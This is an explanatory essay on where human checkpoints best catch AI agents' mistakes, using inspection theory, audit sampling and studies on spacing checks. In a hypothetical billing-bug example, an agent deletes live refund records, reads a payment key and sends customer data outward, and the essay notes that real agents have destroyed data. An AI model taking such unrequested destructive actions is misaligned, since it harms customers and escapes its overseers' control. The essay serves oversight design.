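# Where human checkpoints do the most good in an AI agent's workflow

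## The points in an agent's work where a person can check it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other systems. Coding agents write and change software, while operations agents act on live systems such as servers, databases and cloud accounts. Both now work for long stretches with nobody watching, and the people responsible for them have time to look at only a small part of what they do. A checkpoint is a point where a person looks at an agent's work and can change what happens next. Teams can place one before the work starts, before a particular step, before finished code is merged into the main program, just before release, or after everything has happened. Teams need to know which of these prevents the most harm for the attention it takes.

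Where a person can check the work matters more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot's mistake usually stays on the screen as text, but *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in live software the same mistake can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer.

### A billing bug

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when the page is slow and they press "pay" again. An employee asks a coding agent to find out why and fix it. The shop's database has a table with one row for each charge. The agent finds that the code never checks whether the customer has already paid for an order, and can't, because the table has no column for the order number. The fix needs a few new lines of code and a new column for the order number, with a rule that no two rows may share the same one.

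Once the agent fills in the order numbers for past charges, the database will reject the new rule because the old double charges break it. The quickest way past the error is to delete the duplicate rows, but those rows are the shop's only list of the customers it owes refunds.

The agent does most of its work through commands, which are lines of text that tell a computer to do something, such as run the shop's automated tests or delete a folder. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers information, acts, checks the result and repeats, sometimes for dozens of actions. The agent can run any command that its user could run, so if the employee's computer can reach the live database, the agent probably can too.

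### The plan

The earliest checkpoint is plan approval, where a person accepts or rejects the agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Claude Code has a mode for this. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and the program normally blocks changes to the code until the user accepts. The user can accept the plan and let the agent continue, accept it but review every edit, send it back with comments, or rewrite it in a text editor.

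Plans vary widely in what they show. The review tool in *Waypoint* (2026) shows the scope of the work, the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each, the options it rejected, and the tests the result must pass. It marks the items that need a human decision. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), the agent also lists the files it will change and the side effects it expects. At the shop, the list of side effects is the part to read, because anyone in the accounts department would quickly strike out "delete duplicate charges".

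Almost nothing has taken effect at this stage, so there is almost nothing to undo. But the person can review only what the agent plans to do, and our agent may not plan to delete anything until an hour later, when the database rejects its new rule. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* tries to deal with this by having the agent log every departure from the plan. A change outside the listed files is also supposed to stop the work, but the automatic check behind that rule detects changes in only one folder, so it would miss changes to database rows.

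### The single action

In action approval, a person accepts or rejects one command or file change before the agent carries it out, usually through a permission prompt. Claude Code's Manual mode pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Refusing an action prevents all of the harm it would have done, but doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions, which have already taken effect.

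The person may not be able to tell from the prompt what the command will do. Many web shops run on Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, where a change to a database table begins as a file called a migration. Ruby on Rails' *Active Record Migrations* explains that the file does nothing until somebody runs a command, `bin/rails db:migrate`, which carries out every migration still waiting. The prompt shows only that command, so if the agent has written a deletion into the migration, the person has to open the file to see it. By default the command changes the developer's practice copy of the database, but one added setting makes it change the live one.

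*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) describes the same pattern in cloud systems, where a two-word command creates whatever other files specify, including who gets access to what. Users can also grant a standing approval, which lets a matching command run again without a prompt. An employee who grants one for the migration command on Monday may have approved whatever migration the agent writes on Thursday.

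More informative approval requests would help reviewers. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that each request include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent has done so far. It also advises against requiring approval for every action, because that severely slows routine work. It recommends letting low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, notifying an operator when medium-risk actions run, and holding only high-risk or irreversible actions until a person approves them.

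Many users of Claude Code now see few permission prompts. Recent versions start interactive sessions in "auto mode", where a second model, rather than a person, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. This changes what is left for people to catch. Anthropic's list of actions blocked by default includes migrations on live systems, mass deletion in cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and merging code that no human has approved. The company also warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

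### The pull request

A repository holds a project's files and their history, and each commit is a recorded snapshot of those files. The agent commits to a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code unchanged. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that becomes part of the main code only when someone merges it.

In merge review, a person examines a pull request before it is merged. On GitHub, a website where many teams keep their repositories, the reviewer gets a description, the commit history, automated test results and a line-by-line display of what the agent added and removed, as *About pull requests* explains. For the billing bug, this might be forty lines that add a new check to the payment code and a migration to create the column. Unlike someone answering the agent's prompts, the reviewer sees the whole change at once, and can reject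 it before it reaches the main code or the customers. Even after a merge, the code is easy to restore. GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* describes a button that creates a second pull request reversing the first.

Teams can require this checkpoint. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes rules that block a merge until the tests pass and a chosen number of people have approved it. By default the rules do not apply to administrators, so an agent using an administrator's account may be able to merge without meeting them.

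An approval is also weak evidence that anyone understood the change. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) follow agents' work through nine events, from task assignment to deployment, and examine what record each leaves. An approved pull request shows that someone with the authority to approve the change did so, but not what that person understood or whether they opened the migration.

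### The release

Merging doesn't affect the shop's customers, because production, the live system they use, is still running the old version. Deployment installs the new version there and, in our case, also runs the migration on the live database. A release gate is a check between merging and deployment.

The gate can be a person. Under GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers, and one of them has to approve the job. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the reviewer sees the waiting job, the name of the system it will change, and a box for a comment. After approval, the job runs and can use the passwords and keys for that system. Just before approving is the last time the reviewer can ask whether there is a recent backup, because the code has already passed review but the database table has not yet changed.

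Tests never cover everything, and some faults appear only with real customers, so Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing it with the old one. If the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%, and the team can go back to the old version before most customers notice. Comparing error rates may still miss a billing fault, because a charge for the wrong amount goes through without an error. Such a fault is a silent defect, a fault in finished work that the available tests do not reveal.

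Hilton (2017) explains in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, an account of practice at Google, that rolling back a release is harder when the database has changed, because nobody has tested the old version of the program with the new table. Hilton's solution is to release in three steps. When adding a column, the team first releases a version that behaves like the old one but can handle the new column, then changes the table, and then releases the version that uses the column. The team can then roll back either version without touching the table. Somebody has to plan this order well before the release gate, because by then the agent has probably put everything into one pull request.

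### The audit

An audit is a review of all or a sample of an agent's work after it has taken effect. The auditor can see more than earlier reviewers could: which commands ran, what they returned and what happened to customers. Claude Code saves every message, action and result of a session to a file on the user's computer, which provides much of the information an auditor needs. AWS advises teams to log each human decision too, with the reviewer's name, the reason and the time.

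By then the harm has happened, and how much of it the shop can repair depends on how it prepared. The database program PostgreSQL can restore a database to any moment since the last full backup if the team has also kept a continuous log of changes. Without a backup the shop would lose its deleted rows for good. With the backup and the log it could recover them, but someone would have to reconcile them with the orders that have come in since. Even an audit that comes too late for any repair can lead the shop to revoke the agent's access to the live database before the next task.

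### Code and actions

Merge review covers only code, and much of what an agent does is not code. Suppose the agent never writes the deletion into a migration. Instead, while investigating, it removes the duplicate rows from the live database with a single command. It then opens a file containing the secret key that lets the shop's software take card payments, and sends a log full of customers' names to an outside service to find out what an error means. Afterwards it opens a pull request with the same forty good lines. Even a perfect reviewer would rightly approve the pull request, because the code is good and the other actions don't appear in it. Agents have destroyed real companies' data by acting directly on live systems.

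A pull request can't show these steps because it only compares two sets of files in a repository. Reading a secret changes no file, sending a copy elsewhere leaves the original as it was, and the database is outside the repository. Stopping these steps would have required an action checkpoint, and finding them later would require a log of actions.

Actions also differ in how fully they can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts them into four classes. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing in the outside world. Some are reversible, meaning an exact opposite action restores what was there. Some are compensable, meaning they have no exact opposite but a further step can make the result acceptable. The rest, such as deleting the only copy of some data, are irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats clearing a draft as reversible, a mistaken notification as compensable by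 a cancellation message, and completing a financial settlement as irreversible. Refunding a double charge is compensation, because the customer was still short of the money for a week. The first class needs some care too. Reading the payment key changes nothing in the outside world, but the key stays in the agent's session log until someone removes it, and the shop may have to replace it.

The dividing line often runs between an agent's own workspace and everything beyond it. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which a system can roll back, from messages and network requests, which it may only be able to delay or compensate for. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that the agent does not own a payment or message once it has been sent. Claude Code's undo function has a similar boundary. The program saves a copy of each file before editing it, which the user can restore, but Anthropic notes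 that this covers only edits made with the agent's editing tools. It does not cover changes that a command makes to files or changes to a remote database.

Action checkpoints, by contrast, can miss problems in the combined result. A person who approves forty small edits separately may find each one reasonable and never notice that together they still charge some customers twice. A database migration is both code and an action, because running it changes the database. If the shop makes its agent put every database change in a migration and gives it no direct access to the live database, a deletion has to pass through merge review, where someone can see it.

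### Four measures

Four measures allow a comparison between checkpoints as different as a permission prompt and an audit.

- **Catch rate** is the share of harmful actions or defects reaching a checkpoint that the checkpoint stops or finds.
- **Recoverable share** is the part of a loss that people can still undo when they find the fault. It is the whole loss if the action has not run yet, and may be nothing if the data is gone.
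- **Cost in human time** includes the time an agent's work stands still waiting for an answer, if that holds up other people.
- **Share of the work covered** is how much of what the agent does passes the checkpoint at all. Merge review may cover every line of code and none of the commands.

The share of harm a checkpoint prevents is the share it covers, multiplied by the fraction the reviewer catches and the fraction of that which can still be prevented or reversed. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that 60% of the harm an agent might do lies in its code. A merge review that catches half of this before any of it takes effect prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 1, or 30% of the total. An audit of one task in ten might catch 90% of the harm in those tasks, including harm from actions other than code, but with only a third of the loss still recoverable. It prevents 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.33, or about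 3%. Better backups could raise the recoverable share to 90%, and the audit would then prevent about 8% with the same catch rate. Dividing each result by the hours the checkpoint takes gives the harm prevented per hour of attention.

The sum is rough because it leaves out what an audit does for later tasks and treats the four measures as independent. In practice, more permission prompts cover more of the work, but the person answering them may read each one less carefully. The sum should also weight coverage by danger. If only one of a thousand commands in a session touches the live database, a checkpoint on that command alone may cover most of the harm the agent could do.

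## What inspection theory says about approving, sampling and reviewing

Long before AI agents existed, factory managers with a few inspectors had to decide whether to check parts on arrival, between steps or at the end, and whether to check all of them or only some. Engineers and statisticians have published on this problem since the 1960s, and most of their arithmetic also applies to checking agents' work. It applies less well where it assumes that inspectors stay equally careful however much they inspect.

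### The value of one check

Suppose an action has probability p of being harmful and would cause a loss L if it went ahead, and a reviewer catches a harmful action with probability d. Checking before the action can prevent the whole loss, so it saves p × d × L on average. Checking afterwards can recover only a share r of the loss, so it saves p × d × r × L on average. Either check is worth doing if its average saving outweighs the reviewers' time and the delay.

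The table below shows this calculation for deleting a table in a live database and for editing a file on a branch. All the figures are illustrative and based on the assumption that someone answering a permission prompt catches 30% of harmful actions, while a later reviewer, who can see more of the work, catches 60%.

| | Dropping a production table | Editing a file on a branch |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, p | 0.001 | 0.02 |
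| Loss, L | $100,000 | $100 |
| Recoverable share, r | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Value of approval beforehand (d = 0.3) | $30 | $0.60 |
| Value of a later check (d = 0.6) | $6 | $1.14 |

For the database table, approval is worth five times as much as the later check, even though the approver catches half as many harmful actions. For the file, the later check is worth nearly twice as much as approval. At $100 an hour for a reviewer's time, $30 pays for 18 minutes of thought before the agent drops the table, and $0.60 pays for 22 seconds on the file.

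Both formulas contain p and L, so these cancel out when a team compares the two checks. Approval is the better choice whenever its catch rate exceeds the later check's catch rate multiplied by r. With catch rates of 30% and 60%, the two are equal when half the loss is recoverable. A team can estimate r by testing, for example, whether it could restore a table, whereas p for a rare disaster is mostly guesswork. The team still needs rough figures for p and L to decide whether any check is worth making.

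It can also do both. Once an approver has stopped 30% of the harmful drops, the later check is worth $4.20 instead of $6, because fewer of them reach it. Together the two people catch 72% if they miss things independently. But they may miss the same drops, for example because neither thinks to open the migration file, and then the second check adds nothing.

An approver can also refuse a good action by mistake. With p at 0.001, an approver who wrongly refuses 1% of good actions refuses about 33 good actions for every harmful one they catch. If each mistaken refusal wastes $20 of somebody's time, this reduces the $30 value of approving a table drop by only 20 cents, but reduces the value of approving a file edit by a third.

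### Check everything or nothing

The statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out when a factory should inspect the parts it buys. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter on quality control, explains the rule from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. Let k1 be the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a finished product because a bad part got into it. The factory should inspect none of the parts if the share of bad ones is below k1/k2, and all of them if it is above.

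Inspecting a part costs k1 and saves, on average, the share of bad parts times k2. Both amounts are the same for every part, so the rule is to inspect either all of them or none.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tests every circuit it buys, at $0.30 each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit costs $30, so the break-even rate is 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits are bad, so the company loses almost 30 cents on every test, or $17.76 on a television with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store can check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later costs $500, so the break-even rate is 0.05%. Mistakes occur in 0.1% of transactions, so the store should check them all.

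For an agent's actions, the rule needs a catch rate, d, because people miss things. Approval pays when p is above c/(d × L), where c is the cost of one approval. Suppose answering a prompt costs $2, including the interruption. With the illustrative figures above, requiring approval for every table drop pays if more than one in 15,000 would be harmful. For file edits, it pays only if more than one in 15 would be harmful, so it doesn't pay at 2%. Checking each file later for $2 doesn't pay either, but a merge review covers many edits at once. A review of forty edits is worth about $46, or 27 minutes of a reviewer's time.

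So a team should sort actions into classes, then check every action in some classes and none in the others. This is roughly the tiered approval that AWS recommends. Asking for approval on a random third of table drops makes no sense by this arithmetic.

SPC for Excel lists four assumptions behind the rule: there is only one kind of part, the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, the product always fails that test if the part is bad and passes if it is good, and the factory has spares to replace bad parts. Agents' work breaks several of these assumptions. Code that sometimes charges customers twice may pass every test, and the team then has to cover the customers' losses, which can far exceed the cost of fixing the code before release. A deleted record may also have no copy to replace it.

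### Inspections along a production line

An agent's task, like a product, goes through several stages, and a fault can enter at any of them. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, varied both the amount and the location of inspection to find the combination with the lowest total cost of inspection and scrap. Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, describes the result as inspecting either everything or nothing at each possible inspection point, which is the same answer as Deming's, applied to a whole line.

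The remaining problem is choosing where to put the checkpoints. An agent's task with five possible checkpoints (plan, action, merge, release and audit) allows 32 combinations. A line with 21 stages allows more than two million, according to *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011). Trippi's method, adapted from an earlier model, avoids calculating the cost of every combination. For each pair of points, it calculates the cost of inspecting at the later point if the previous inspection was at the earlier one. The cheapest plan is then the shortest route from one end of the line to the other, with costs in place of distances. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* extends this kind of model to factories with a limited supply of inspectors.

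Several of the factors that Trippi lists favour checking early:

- **Wasted work.** Anything the factory does to an item after spoiling it is wasted. A wrong plan likewise wastes the agent's session and the time of whoever reviews the pull request. Early approval is therefore worth p × d × (L + W), where W is the work it saves. This can justify reading a plan even when everything the agent would do is reversible.
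- **Checks that become impossible.** A worker may be able to test an assembly easily until its outer casing goes on, and not at all afterwards. Once our agent has deleted the duplicate charges, an auditor can't use them to see who is owed a refund.
- **Faults that nobody can repair.** If a machine removes too little metal, a worker can put the part through again. If it removes too much, the part is scrap. An inspection just before the cut is worth more than one just after it.

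The advantage of late inspection is that one check covers all the earlier stages. Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006), in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies in discrete-part manufacturing*, describe the trade-off. Inspecting only finished products is cheap, but scrapping one is expensive, and the inspector often learns little about what went wrong. Inspecting unfinished products costs more, but scrapping them costs less and the cause is easier to trace. Merge review covers an agent's file edits but not the commands it runs, so a team can sensibly wait until the merge to review edits but require approval before the agent drops a table.

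In Trippi's computed examples, choosing slightly the wrong inspection points had fairly little effect on the total cost. This is reassuring for ordinary code review, but it probably doesn't extend to irreversible actions, because Trippi modelled a line where one spoiled unit leaves the rest of the lot intact, whereas one bad command can empty a whole database.

Of the 58 older models that Mandroli and colleagues sort by inspection accuracy, 32 assume that inspectors never make a mistake. Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018), in *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning*, call this assumption unrealistic. Mistakes can change which policy is best as well as its cost. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, allowed inspectors to err and found that the best policy at each stage usually, but not always,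 still divides into one region where the factory inspects and one where it doesn't. A single cut-off for "risky enough to check" is therefore a good starting point for a team, but it may not always be the best policy.

### Why sample at all

There are two good reasons to audit one session in twenty, even though doing so looks like a mistake if the choice is to audit every session or none.

Deming's rule depends on p, the defect rate, which somebody has to measure. Even where the rule favors no inspection, SPC for Excel cautions that the factory must keep checking enough parts to know that the supplier's defect rate is stable. An agent's fault rate is likely to be less stable than a circuit supplier's, because the vendor may replace the model or employees may start giving the agent harder work. If the break-even rate for some kind of action is 5%, and the true rate could be 1% or 10%, a sample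 can show whether the true rate is above or below break-even.

The other is that a finding can change later work. Mandroli and colleagues distinguish inspection that removes bad products from measurement that traces the cause. Removing bad products protects customers, but the process keeps making them at the same rate. An audit that finds a fault may lead a team to remove a permission, add a test or rewrite the agent's instructions, any of which also protects sessions that nobody audits.

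Preventing future failures can be worth far more than repairing the one an audit finds. Suppose a fault occurs in 1% of sessions and costs $500 each time, an auditor notices it half the time, and only a tenth of the loss is recoverable by then. The repair is worth 25 cents per audit. But if the team would otherwise run another 1,000 sessions before noticing the fault, finding it now prevents ten more failures, which would have cost $5,000. Each audit has a 0.5% chance of finding the fault, so the prevention is worth $25 per audit. That justifies a $10 audit, even though the repair alone would not.

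Each further audit is worth slightly less than the last, because an earlier one may already have found the fault. On these figures, audits stop being worth their $10 cost somewhere past the 180th.

### What a clean sample proves

Let f be the share of sessions that contain a certain fault. If a team audits n sessions at random, the chance that it finds at least one case is

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

The chance that one audit samples a faulty session and detects the fault is f × d. The chance that it finds nothing is 1 − f × d, so the chance that n audits in a row find nothing is (1 − f × d)^n.

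If a fault occurs in 1% of sessions and an audit of a faulty session catches it half the time, 300 audits have a 78% chance of finding at least one case, and 600 audits have a 95% chance.

A team that audits 300 random sessions and finds no faults can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1%, because at that rate it would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a month could still have nearly 100 faulty ones. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% with the same confidence takes about 600 clean audits, and ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Random audits are therefore a reasonable way to find common faults, but not to guard against a rare disaster such as a dropped database table.

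Even these limited conclusions depend on d, the auditor's catch rate, which the team may not know. If the session log doesn't record what the agent sent to an outside service, d is zero for that kind of leak, and clean audits are no evidence that it didn't happen. The formula also assumes that the team picks sessions at random and that the fault rate stays constant. If the vendor changes the model halfway through the 300 sessions, the team has two separate samples of 150.

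### When reviewers are scarce

So far, each check has had a fixed cost, but real reviewers have a queue, and an hour spent on one pull request delays all the others. The manufacturing literature mostly avoids this problem. Shetwan and colleagues observe that long inspections strain inspectors' capacity and may lead to more errors, but most of the models they reviewed simply convert inspection time into money.

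Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, put the queue in. In their model, AI drafts arrive at a team of reviewers, and errors that escape review come back later as repair work for the same team. A reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and decides how long to spend on it. Review has diminishing returns, since the first minutes catch the easiest errors. The reviewer should check a draft only if the estimated chance of an error is above

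θ / (κ × K)

Here K is the loss from an escaped error, κ (kappa) measures how quickly review removes risk, and θ (theta) is the cost of a reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. This is close to Deming's k1/k2, except that inspection costs more as the queue grows.

In their worked example, the drafts become riskier while the number arriving stays the same. Riskier drafts need more checking and repair, so the queue grows and θ roughly triples. The threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Under their formula, a draft with a 50% chance of error gets about 46 minutes of review before the change and 13 minutes after it, and the share of such errors that review removes falls from 79% to 34%. The reviewers are no more tired or careless than before. They spend less time on a draft of the same risk because, with a longer queue, that is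 the best use of their time.

Repairs can also lengthen the queue even when AI saves time on average. Bartolucci and Vivo compare jobs that take one hour by hand with AI drafts that take half an hour to review, 15% of which come back for a long repair. The AI route averages 0.85 hours per job, but unless the team is already busy, jobs wait longer than they would if people did everything by hand, because an occasional long repair holds up every job behind it. Repairing a missed defect therefore leaves less attention for catching the next one.

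Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has shown that code reviewers behave this way. The model also treats the team as a single pool, although a few senior engineers may be the bottleneck. And it assumes that errors are accidental. Someone trying to get bad work through could use a fixed threshold to avoid checks, so Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random. This is another reason to sample work that looks safe.

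### How good the reviewers have to be

A reviewer who makes more mistakes also has to review more. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gave an answer and its confidence in that answer. The researchers accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. They looked for the threshold that met a reliability target with the least human work.

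The researchers didn't have a clinician review the answers. They assumed that one would get 90% of them right, then repeated the analysis with other accuracy rates. Across all the systems and a range of targets, an average of 53.0% of cases needed review if reviewers were right 90% of the time, 76.3% if they were right 80% of the time, and 38.9% if they were always right. At 80%, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target sent every case to a person, so the agent saved no review.

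A simplified example shows why the effect is so large. Suppose a team's unreviewed answers are right 80% of the time, and the target is 85%. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time add ten percentage points of accuracy on the cases they review, so they must review half the cases to reach the target. Reviewers who are right 86% of the time add only six points, so they must review five out of six cases. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time add nothing, so no amount of review will reach the target.

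How well the team can tell which work to check also matters. Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, had almost the same accuracy alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. These percentages come from medical records and won't transfer to code, but the same arithmetic should apply wherever a team uses a warning sign to decide which finished work a person will see.

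### If people catch less when asked more

Chatrath and colleagues assume that reviewers stay equally accurate as the number of reviews rises, and the formula p × d × L relies on the same assumption. This is the most doubtful assumption for permission prompts. An inspector with a gauge may measure the hundredth part as well as the first, but a person who has just approved 99 harmless commands may not read the next one.

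Suppose a session contains the two illustrative actions from earlier, with one table drop and 99 file edits. If the agent asks only about the table drop, the person catches a harmful drop 30% of the time, and the prompt prevents $30 of expected harm. If the agent asks about all 100 actions and the catch rate falls to 10% as a result, the table prompt prevents $10 of expected harm and each file prompt prevents 20 cents. The total is $29.80, slightly less than the table prompt prevents on its own.

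Asking about everything also takes time. If each extra prompt takes ten seconds and a person's time costs $100 an hour, the 99 file prompts cost $27.50, and the catch rate would have to stay above 19% to make them worthwhile. Even this calculation overstates the prompts' value, because a merge reviewer will see the file edits anyway.

The 10% is invented, and only experiments can show how far catch rates fall. But if more prompts lower d, the all-or-nothing rule no longer holds for each class of action separately, because a prompt about a file makes the prompt about the database less effective. A team then has to count the attention each prompt takes from the others, and a prompt that looks worth 60 cents by itself can have a negative value. A team that responds to poor reviewing by sending its reviewers more work could also make the reviewing worse. If the extra load lowers their accuracy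 again, the share they need to review rises again.

Another weakness of expected loss is that it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a certain loss of $100, though a small company may survive many $100 losses but not a single $100,000 loss. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional limit on the average loss in the worst cases. A team without enough data to estimate that average could use a cruder rule and require approval for any action that could put the company out of business, even if p × d × L is less than the cost of the prompt.

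## How far apart to space checks in a long task

The value of a single check depends on the chance of harm, the size of the loss and how often the reviewer catches the problem. But an agent may take dozens of steps in a session, and a person could stop it for a check after any of them. The value of each check then also depends on how long the agent has run since the last one. After a longer run, an error may have spoiled more work, and the person has more to look through to find it.

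In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the spacing of checks as a scheduling problem, looking for the checkpoints that get a user to a correct result in the least time.

### What people do when an agent goes wrong

The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents on five tasks, including ordering pizza ingredients, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and cooking in the video game *Overcooked*. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four.

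Most of them handled errors the same way. They checked whether the result was right (confirmation). If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the start until they found the first bad one (diagnosis). Then they told the agent what to change (correction) and waited while it repeated that step and everything after it (redo).

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was no better, and one said they would "rather do it" themselves. A check partway through is a compromise. It adds one more confirmation, but if something is wrong, the person only has to go back to the last step they confirmed.

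### Working backwards from the last step

Suppose a person knows that the first i steps are right and will next look after step j. Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected time from there to a correct finish as

T[i, j] = confirm + q × V[j] + Σ f(m) × (diagnose + correct + redo + V[m − 1])

Here q is the chance that steps i + 1 to j are all correct. V[j] is the expected time remaining after step j if the person places the remaining checks as well as possible, so it is the lowest value of T[j, k] over all possible next checks k. The sum covers the cases where at least one step is wrong, with f(m) as the chance that step m is the first wrong one, for each m from i + 1 to j. In each case, the person inspects steps i + 1 to m and corrects step m, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The person can then be sure only of the first m − 1 steps, because the agent may get step m wrong again.

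The formula leaves out the first run of each step, which takes the same time under every schedule. The researchers also drop the correction time when they compare schedules, since somebody has to correct each error no matter when it is found.

Each value of T depends on later values of V, so the program starts at the end, where V is zero, and works backwards. In the researchers' example, an agent takes five steps with success chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step. If the person knows that the first four steps are right, the only possible next check is after step 5. It takes 1 unit. There is a 15% chance that step 5 is wrong, which costs 1 unit to diagnose, 1 to redo, and then the same expected time over again:

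V[4] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V[4]), so V[4] = 1.3 / 0.85 = 1.53

With three steps known to be right, the next check can come after step 4, which gives an expected time of 3.06, or after step 5, which gives 2.39, so the program keeps the second option. Repeating this comparison back to the start gives the following table.

| Steps the person knows are right | Best next check | Expected time still to come |
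|---|---|---|
| First four | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| First three | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| First two | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| First one | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The person should check the work after step 2 and, if steps 1 and 2 are both right, again after step 5. This schedule takes 7.51 units on average, compared with 8.96 for checking every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end. If the person finds that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the next check should come after step 3 instead.

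### Closer together where the agent is unreliable

The first two steps have a 51% chance of containing an error. Without a check after step 2, that error would spoil the next three steps, so the check saves an average of 0.51 × 3 = 1.53 units of rework and takes at most 1 unit of the person's time. Another check after step 3 would save only about 0.45 units of rework and diagnosis, because step 3 is right nine times out of ten.

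Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated task of 16 steps. They set reliability at 75% for four steps in the middle, compared with 90% for the steps before them and 95% for the steps after. The best schedule put more of its checks in the middle steps.

Checking a good run too often may also do damage, which the model does not account for. In *Cadence* (2026), a second language model read a coding agent's recent work at fixed intervals and gave it advice. The agent solved 24% of the 155 software tasks it had failed alone when it was inspected every 3 steps, and 14% when it was inspected every 15. On the 145 tasks it had solved alone, it did better with fewer inspections. A person's advice may not have the same effect, but an interval that suits a struggling agent can evidently be wrong for one that is doing well.

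For an agent whose steps are all equally reliable, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a simpler rule. Let ε (epsilon) be the chance that a step is wrong, and c the cost of a check, measured in agent steps. If the agent stops every k steps and repeats the whole stretch whenever the check fails, checking adds about c/k to the cost of each step and rework adds about ε × k. The total is lowest when these are equal, at roughly

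k = √(c/ε)

The researchers tested the exact version of this rule on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got about 4.9% of steps wrong. A program did the checking, and they set the cost of each check. When a check cost as much as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the cheapest interval they tried was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted.

The number of checks needed falls only with the square root of the error rate, so an agent that makes a hundredth as many errors still needs about a tenth as many checks. Suppose a check takes as long as four steps. If 5% of steps are wrong, the exact rule gives a check every 7 steps, and about 30% of checks find something. If 0.05% are wrong, the spacing grows to about 87 steps, and only about 4% of checks find anything, so the person checking may well stop reading carefully.

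In Zhou and colleagues' model, the agent repeats only the steps from the first error onwards, so delaying a check adds less rework and the best schedule spaces checks further apart. For their 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step when the agent is right 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when it is right 99% of the time.

Another reason to check early is that later reviews take more effort if the reviewer has to reread the whole draft each time. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the work goes on. They also had an agent build ten web pages in ten stages each, with three reviews per page. Pages reviewed after stages 1, 3 and 6 had an average quality score of 7.74 out of 10, about the same as the 7.56 for evenly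 spaced reviews, but required less reading. Reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 required the most reading, and those pages scored 6.58. Language models served as both reviewer and judge, so the experiment did not test the effects of human fatigue or boredom. The argument for early checks is also weaker when a person can approve each part once without having to reread it later.

### The test with 48 people

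Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. The agents were simulations with fixed speeds and planned errors. Each participant supervised three tasks: a shopping task of 8 steps, an image-editing task of 12 and an *Overcooked* task of 16. They supervised each task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. A seventh trial contained no error, so that participants wouldn't always expect one.

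Intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for *Overcooked* and 7% for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end.

Nearly all of the benefit came from trials with early errors. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% in those trials and by about 2% when the error came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The average covers only trials with an error. About a third of real runs would have no errors at the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, and an extra check can only add time to those runs.

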